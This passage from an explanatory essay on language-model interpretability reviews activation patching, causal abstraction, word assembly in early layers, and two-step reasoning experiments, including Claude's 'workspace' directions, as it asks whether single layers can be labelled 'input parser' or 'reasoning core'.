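Ensign and Garriga-Alonso put corrupted data into the part of every layer that moves information between tokens. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82 percent of them. Layer 0 seems to matter mainly for what it does to each token separately. Swapping single components within layer 39 indicated that the layer moves information about each name one position forward. It is still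 unclear why the model does this.

### Swaps that an algorithm predicts

A recovery of 0.75 shows that an activation carries relevant information, but many different algorithms could use it. A stricter test is to write down one algorithm first and use it to predict the result of each swap. *Causal Abstraction* calls such swaps interchange interventions. The algorithm is a good abstraction of the network if swapping one of its variables always has the same effect on the answer as swapping the corresponding activations.

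The paper's example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results.

| Run | Does the first pair match? | Does the second pair match? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
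| Base, with the first check taken from the source | No | No | True |

Both inputs have the answer "false", but under the algorithm, swapping the first check should produce "true". If swapping the corresponding neurons also makes the network output "true", those neurons can't simply have carried over the source input's answer.

Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so each check has 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. The paper describes a network built by hand for this task that passes every test.

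A model could handle subject–verb agreement by finding the number of the subject and then choosing the verb. If a layer's contribution at some position represents that number, copying it from "The dogs near the gate" into "The key to the cabinet" should make the model produce "are". Copying it from "The dog near the gate" should not change the verb, even though the noun is different. These tests would probably reveal whether the layer had only passed on the noun itself rather than its number.

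An ablation study yields no such predictions, because its only variable records whether the ablation is in place. The same is true of erasing a property that a probe has found. Neither high-level description has a variable for the property and its possible values, so these experiments can suggest that the network uses the property but not how it does so.

A high score in a swap test depends on how the researcher matched activations to variables. Guo and colleagues mention a critique by Sutter and colleagues that such scores prove too little unless researchers limit the kind of matching they allow. If the matching is flexible enough, it could do part of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

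### Full stops and question marks

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested necessity and sufficiency across the layers of three models: GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained the models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown, and the models reached 93 to 96 percent accuracy.

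Earlier research had suggested that models collect information about a sentence at its punctuation marks. Chauhan and colleagues tested whether the activations at full stops and question marks were necessary by setting them to zero after one layer at a time. They then tested whether those activations were sufficient by setting all the others to zero.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
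|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient after layers 12, 15 and 17 but not necessary after any of them. A label like "punctuation summariser" for a middle layer might therefore fit GPT-2 but not the other two models.

The label would be too strong even for GPT-2. Chauhan and colleagues zeroed the whole output of each layer, including everything earlier layers had added at those positions. The results show where the information is after a given layer, but not which layer added it. The question mark also comes at or near the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so late layers may well depend on that position whatever character is there.

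After layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was sufficient for high accuracy. But zeroing only the full stops at the same layer made accuracy low, even though the question mark was intact. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the remaining tokens "dilute" the question mark. When they kept the question mark, removed the full stops and restored a growing share of the other tokens, accuracy fell as that share rose. The question mark's sufficiency depended on removing competing activations, so it doesn't show what the layer does in the intact model.

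The researchers took the activation at the first full stop of one text, for instance after "Ben is purple", and put it at the first full stop of another. They then asked a question about the first text, such as whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, a little over 20 percent of answers matched the swapped-in text when the swap was made in the first layers. That share jumped to about 60 percent at layer 4 and then fell. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the sentence without its full stop worked well in the early layers and stopped working at about layer 4. This fits the idea that information moves from the sentence to its full stop around that layer.

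Chauhan and colleagues swapped single words in rules. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", replacing the activation at "happy" changed about half of GPT-2's answers as predicted at the first layer, but only about 5 percent from layer 6 on. In rules such as "All blue things are nice", replacing the activation at "nice" changed the answer as predicted in about 40 percent of cases or more at every layer of all three models. The models seem to use information from the consequent of an "if" rule mainly in early layers, but from the predicate of an "all" rule throughout. Chauhan and colleagues caution that the effect could reflect general processing of grammar instead of reasoning.

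### How the prompts and the score affect the result

Khemais reports that Zhang and Nanda (2024) examined how much conclusions from patching depend on the corrupted prompt and the score. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso followed Zhang and Nanda's advice for tasks like the Mary and John example and used a normalised logit difference, because accuracy misses some of the information. In the cabinet example, a patch that raised the score from −2 to −0.5 would have a recovery of 0.25, but accuracy would not change because the model would still answer "is".

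The choice of corrupted prompt can change which heads appear important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts without a repeated name, one induction head in GPT-2 small had the second-largest noising effect. When they exchanged the two names instead, that head and the other three induction heads dropped out of the top 26. After the exchange, the clean and corrupted prompts both contain a repeated name, so the activations of a head that responds to repetition differ less between them.

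Using similar prompts keeps the patched activations closer to normal and makes the results of copying in either direction agree, but it fails to reveal any component that responds to both prompts in the same way. It is probably best to choose prompts whose difference fits the label being tested. For example, a test of an "input parser" needs prompts that differ in their grammatical structure and as little else as possible.

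Guo and colleagues reduced the problem of unnatural mixtures by taking each replacement from one of the ten prompts most similar to the original. They compared the score and the size of each layer's direct contribution to it. They also excluded any part whose effect was larger than their theory allows for a valid swap. The ranking of the main parts was stable when they varied how similar the prompts had to be.

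Compensation affects patching as well as ablation. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched corrupted activations into the 26 heads known to take part in the Mary-and-John task, and the score fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the 26 were intact but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the 26 were corrupted. Testing one component at a time cannot reveal this reversal, so a claim about a layer should include the state of the other layers.

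### Where a fact is and where to change it

The layer where patching locates a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. Meng and colleagues (2022) used patching to locate facts in the feed-forward parts of middle layers, at the words that name the subject. Hase and colleagues (2023) compared such results with the success of edits at different layers. The strength of a layer's patching effect barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and edits often succeeded in layers that patching had not identified.

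An edit can succeed at a layer that patching does not identify as important, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a map of layers to choose where to edit. It is less clear that this counts against the map. Patching shows that a layer's activation normally differs between inputs in a way that matters to the answer, while successful editing shows that the layer can control the answer. An edit to a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one contributed, and an edit to an earlier layer can change what a later one receives. In the toy model, changing what layer 1 writes can produce any answer to 3 + 4, although the layer has no information about either number. That change would also spoil every other sum, so a good test of editing has to check that unrelated facts stay the same.

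### Patching a single direction

A layer's output can carry many kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes swap only one direction in it, or a small set of directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) warned that this can create an illusion. According to Khemais's summary, such a patch can change a model's behaviour through a direction the model does not normally use.

Suppose, for example, that a layer writes two numbers, *p* and *q*. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make a later layer predict "are". The model gets the information about whether the subject is singular or plural from elsewhere.

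The layer therefore writes (1, 0) for "keys" and (−1, 0) for "key". Now we swap only the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1). That part is (0.5, 0.5) for "keys" and (−0.5, −0.5) for "key". The patched vector for "key" is

$$(-1, 0) - (-0.5, -0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the model's prediction moves towards "are". Swapping the whole output would give (1, 0), which has no effect, and swapping *p* or *q* alone would have no effect either. So the shift towards "are" doesn't establish that the layer stores the subject's number in this direction for later use, although it looks that way.

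Wu and colleagues (2024) defended this kind of method, replying that the definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitively correct explanations also meet it. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how the patches were trained and evaluated. The arithmetic shows that an illusion is possible, so the dispute is mainly about how often illusions occur and how to recognise them. A direction found by searching for the largest effect needs more checking than one chosen in advance, since the search may favour dormant pathways like *q*. For a claim about an entire layer, swapping the layer's full contribution avoids this problem, because the replacement is a vector the layer actually produced.

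## Testing whether layers parse input or carry out reasoning

The label "input parser" could mean that a layer joins the pieces of a word, such as "un", "h" and "appiness", or that it works out grammar, for instance that "keys" rather than "cabinet" is the subject in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". In either case, what an early layer adds to the residual stream should depend on which tokens belong together, and changing that addition should make the model group them differently. A "reasoning core" should produce intermediate results that appear in neither the question nor the answer, and changing one of them should change the answer predictably.

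### Four proposed stages

Early layers are certainly sensitive to damage. Lad and colleagues, who found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested, propose that language models process text in four stages, each covering a range of layers:

| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence besides deleting or swapping layers |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention falls mostly on nearby tokens, and some heads connect the pieces of a word |
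| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes for the sense of an ambiguous word do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common in the last few layers |

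For the second stage, probes trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences were most accurate in the middle layers. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to the residual stream at each depth, still gave very uncertain predictions in those layers, so the models seem to represent a word's meaning before using it to choose the next token. For the third stage, probes on 32 neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens were trained to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

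Sensitivity to deletion is weak evidence for the first stage, because Lad and colleagues have another explanation for it. They infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, which converts each token's starting vector into the format that later layers use. Without it, those layers can't identify the current token, and the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They place word assembly immediately after this layer.

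(One detail of this account seems too strong. Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as depending only on the current token, but its attention part can already read the starting vectors of earlier tokens.)

The attention patterns are better evidence. The share of attention going to nearby tokens declined with depth. Lad and colleagues also compared sequences of 16 tokens whose last four formed a single word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that did not end in such a word. In one early head of Pythia 2.8B, the word's last token attended most strongly to its first, a pattern that was missing from the other sequences. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not whether later layers treat the result as a word.

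### How models assemble words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this more directly, mainly in Llama2-7B. They took 10,000 English words that the model receives as two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping beginnings first and endings last. A simple classifier labelled each item as a word or a nonword using the four most similar vectors in its training data. On vectors from the last token, its accuracy was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13.

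The classifier might only have detected that some tokens often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61 percent. This doesn't fully rule out the co-occurrence explanation, because a classifier that detected only co-occurrence would also do worse with fewer tokens to go on.

They next tested whether the last piece of a word comes to represent the whole word. They split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the starting vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80 percent of the time. When a typing error caused the split, the method recovered the intended word about 40 percent of the time.

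Words that are always split into several tokens have no starting vector of their own for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words with Patchscopes, a form of activation patching in which the model expresses a copied vector as text. They inserted the vector for each word's last token into a second prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word from that single vector in 64 percent of cases. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

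These results show that whole words become readable, but not what makes them readable. Kaplan and colleagues therefore looked for feed-forward parts whose output at the word's last piece resembled the whole word, and removed only those outputs. For each word, this affected about 5 percent of layers, or one or two of the model's 32. As a control, they removed the same number of feed-forward outputs at random.

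| Test on artificially split words | Nothing removed | Random outputs removed | Whole-word outputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last piece resembles the whole word ("eat" + "ing") | 85% | Little change | 18% |
| Model names the capital of a split country name | 88% | 74% | 41% |

The test in the first row is partly circular, because removing vectors that resemble a word makes the sum resemble it less. The test in the second row avoids this problem by scoring the model's answer. Removing the whole-word outputs lowered the score by 33 percentage points more than removing random ones, so the model seems to use the assembled word.

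The timing suggests two steps, the first in attention and the second in the feed-forward layers. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90 percent. Feed-forward outputs that resemble whole words begin to appear around layers 3 and 4. This fits reasonably well with Busigin and Pinter's finding that layer 1 of the same model combines word-pieces, if later layers then add stored information about the word.

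As the whole word becomes readable, its individual tokens become harder to identify. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a long word such as "northeastern" or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell quickly. The drop was much smaller at earlier tokens of a name.

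Feucht and colleagues used this effect to find the units that a model treats as single items. On 500 Wikipedia articles, their method recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b, and 44.9 percent of these were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2 percent of all such words in the articles, and in Llama-3-8b only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were words or names. Feucht and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A linear probe can also fail because the information is still present but in another form, so "erasure" may be too strong a word.

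There is therefore good evidence that the early layers of Llama2-7B assemble words. Kaplan and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B when they split words artificially. But none of these experiments tests grammar, so they don't establish that early layers parse sentences. A model could join "cab" and "inet" perfectly and still choose a verb that agrees with "cabinet" instead of "keys".

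We could easily run the same kind of test on layer 1 of SmolLM2-135M by splitting "eating" into "eat" and "ing", fixing the layer's contribution at "ing" to its average, and checking whether later layers still represent the whole word. Repeating this for every early layer would show whether even the weaker label "word assembler" fits layer 1.

### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that John Lennon performed the song and then recall that he was married to Yoko Ono. "John Lennon" is the kind of intermediate result that a reasoning core should produce. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for such results in six Llama and Pythia models.

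A model could also get the answer right through a shortcut, such as associating "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues therefore excluded questions a model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". For the rest, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the model could put each name into words. They looked for the intermediate answer at the last token of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layers for questions the models answered correctly, with the share of each model's depth in brackets.

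| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer first readable | Final answer first readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 16.2 (51%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) |

We would expect this order if the models answer in two steps, though the gap is under four layers in the 80-layer model. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the end of the question, seven layers at a time. They combined this test with two other measures and detected important information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

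Some results fit the two-step account less well. Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues found the intermediate answer at "Imagine" in only 46 to 75 percent of correctly answered questions. When they looked for it at the end of the question instead, it appeared later on average than the final answer in three of the six models. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show that the steps happen in the wrong order. Biran and colleagues say the models most likely have other ways of reaching the answer too.

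They then studied questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. They hypothesized that the model sometimes finds the answer to the first step, "John Lennon", too late, when the remaining layers no longer have the knowledge needed for the second. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This "back-patching" gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. It corrected the answers to 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

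These rates count a question as solved if at least one pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. It would help to know how often the same number of random disturbances of similar size produce the right answer.

If the hypothesis is correct, that is evidence against a single reasoning core. In both steps the model recalls a fact about a name, but it does so at two different depths and two different positions in the text. The process counts as reasoning because the second step uses the result of the first.

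### Changing an intermediate answer

The Patchscopes results show that a model could read an intermediate answer, not that it normally does. Anthropic researchers tested this by changing such answers in their Claude models. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer *l* affects the final residual stream at the same and all later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

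$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *t* and *t′* are positions in the text. Multiplying the result by the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Because of the averaging, a direction can be active even when the model isn't about to output that token.

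When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the residual stream lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 percent of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

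Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This timing matters because the direction for "spider" might already contain some information about the answer "8", in which case the swap alone would be weak evidence about intermediate steps.

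They also split each concept's representation into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word directions explained only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they held the word directions fixed. A probe trained on the whole vector could easily have relied on the remainder, which has little effect on the answer by itself.

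In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French when asked which language it was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Information about the language must therefore also reach the output by another route.

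Removing the ten most active word directions at every position had similarly selective effects. Accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. The model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. It also did better on GSM8K when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

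Gurnee and colleagues call this set of directions a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. It seems to operate from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. The swaps show that the model uses intermediate concepts carried by the residual stream in that range, but not which layer computed a concept, because they covered many layers and every position in the text.

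The lower limit is uncertain too. Biran and colleagues found that intermediate answers became readable at 14 to 34 percent of the depth, but they used a different method from Gurnee and colleagues, as well as different models and positions. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their method may miss part of the workspace that operates earlier, and their word directions are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Claude.

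They do have separate evidence that something changes at 38 percent. They followed text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' starting vectors. In the early layers, the model's representation shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From 38 percent onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't rely on the word directions, but it shows the model settling on an interpretation of a word rather than reasoning.

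### Comparisons with the brain

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between Claude's workspace and the human one. Their commentary is not fully independent, because it draws on discussions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and the paper it discusses changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues point out important differences, for example that Claude lacks clearly separate processors and the loops through which brain regions send signals back to each other.

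The first version of *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle layers as a core for abstract reasoning that is remarkably similar to the human brain. It assigns this role to layers 11 to 23 in Qwen3-8B-Base, and says that earlier layers supply information and later ones output the result.

Zhang and colleagues mainly measure synergy, the information that two sources provide only together. If we toss two coins, seeing one gives us no information about whether they match, but seeing both gives us one bit, all of it synergy. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector as the model solved GSM8K problems. They classified heads as "abstract" if the lengths for pairs of heads had high synergy over time, and as "memory" if the lengths mostly carried the same information.

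The length of a vector doesn't show what it represents. For example, the output lengths of two heads could jointly predict their future output lengths because both heads respond to punctuation, without either head combining any ideas. High synergy might be a reason to investigate a head further, but it isn't evidence of abstract reasoning.

Removing the "abstract" heads first hurt performance far more than removing "memory" heads or random ones, with a reported drop of up to 400 percent. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percent, so this figure must refer to some other measure. The result suggests that the classification identifies important heads, but not that these heads carry out reasoning.

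Zhang and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping middle layers changed them most, so they conclude that early and late layers are highly redundant. But the last layer has no later layers to affect, so this measure can't detect its importance. The conclusion also conflicts with the collapse that Lad and colleagues saw when they deleted the first layer.

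The comparison with the brain's use of energy is particularly weak because a transformer's layers share one design and do nearly the same amount of computation for each token, however much they change the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues define a layer's "energy" by how much it changes the length and direction of the residual stream, and liken the high values in the middle layers to the brain's consumption of glucose.

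The later version has a more cautious title, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, and disclaims biological equivalence with brains. This change is sensible because a resemblance to the brain would not show whether the middle layers of Qwen3 combine information.

### Moving layers instead of removing them

If each layer had its own fixed job in a sequence, changing the order should do a lot of damage. Yet Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. We can see why by writing out what two layers add in each order:

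$$\text{normal: } x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

$$\text{swapped: } x + f_2(x) + f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big)$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers gives the same result if neither layer's contribution depends on what the other adds. For example, one layer might add information about the topic and the other about the tense. Robustness to swapping is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers depend little on each other, but it doesn't show that they do the same thing.

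We can see the same thing in the toy model that adds two numbers. Its first layer writes 10, its second multiplies by the sum and its third divides by 10. If we swap the second and third layers, the answer is still right, even though one multiplies and the other divides. For 3 + 4, the running value goes from 10 to 1 and then to 7. If we swap the first two layers instead, every answer is 1.

Sun and colleagues also ran layers in parallel, so that each received the same input and none could use what the others added. The models could still solve some kinds of problems, both with parallel layers and with layers run in a different order. Sun and colleagues suggest running layers in parallel to make models faster, with some loss of accuracy.

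Running layers in parallel could be a good test for a "reasoning core", because parallel layers can't carry out one step and then use its result for the next. If a range of layers performs both steps of a two-step question, running them in parallel should reduce accuracy on such questions much more than on questions about either fact alone. If accuracy falls equally on both, those layers probably don't carry out the steps in sequence, or the model fails for a more general reason.

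Running layers twice can even help. Lad and colleagues repeated each layer in a block of five, as in 5, 5, 6, 6 and so on. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, and repeating layers about 80 to 90 percent of the way through also improved its benchmark scores. The researchers take this as evidence that late layers sharpen predictions. Back-patching also runs some layers again on their own output, but its benefit seems to come from giving the model another chance to recall a fact.

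A layer that is useful when applied twice in a row is likely making an adjustment that the model can repeat, since its function can't be limited to one place in the sequence of layers. It is therefore hard to justify giving a single middle layer its own functional label unless an experiment shows that its contribution differs from those of its neighbours.

### Layer, range or circuit

"Detokenization" is the most defensible label for early layers, at least for Llama2-7B, because it describes an operation and several methods support it. But the operation spans a range of layers, with attention first collecting the pieces of a word and feed-forward parts then supplying the whole word. Different words may also depend on different layers in that range. Busigin and Pinter's claim about layer 1 comes closest to identifying a single layer's role, but it covers only part of the process.

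The evidence for the label "input parser" in the grammatical sense is much weaker. Gurnee and colleagues mention that, even in the layers where Claude's workspace is found, low-level features of grammar are common among the features outside the workspace. So the model may not finish processing grammar in the first few layers.

In the two-step experiments, a range of layers covering more than half of Claude's depth carried intermediate results. Calling this range a "reasoning core" would be misleading, because much else happens in the same layers. In those layers, the model can also continue a Spanish passage or judge grammar without depending on the workspace directions.

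Any label for a whole layer also ignores token position. A transformer runs every layer at every token. Around layer 9 of LLaMA 2 7B, the vector at "Imagine" may be coming to represent John Lennon, while the vector at "The", earlier in the prompt, can't represent him because it can't draw on later tokens. For a two-step question, the role belongs to a circuit, which consists of particular components at particular positions and the connections between them. Early layers find the first name, attention carries information about it to the end of the question, and later layers find the second name.

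Layer 11 of SmolLM2-135M lies 38 percent of the way through the model, the same relative depth at which the workspace seems to begin in Claude. This match is weak evidence for the "model brain". It is quite likely a coincidence, since SmolLM2-135M has only 30 layers, and the differences among the Llama and Pythia models show that relative depths don't transfer reliably between models.

We could still check by computing the word directions for SmolLM2 and swapping intermediate concepts in layer 11's own contribution. We might struggle to find enough two-step questions that such a small model answers correctly.
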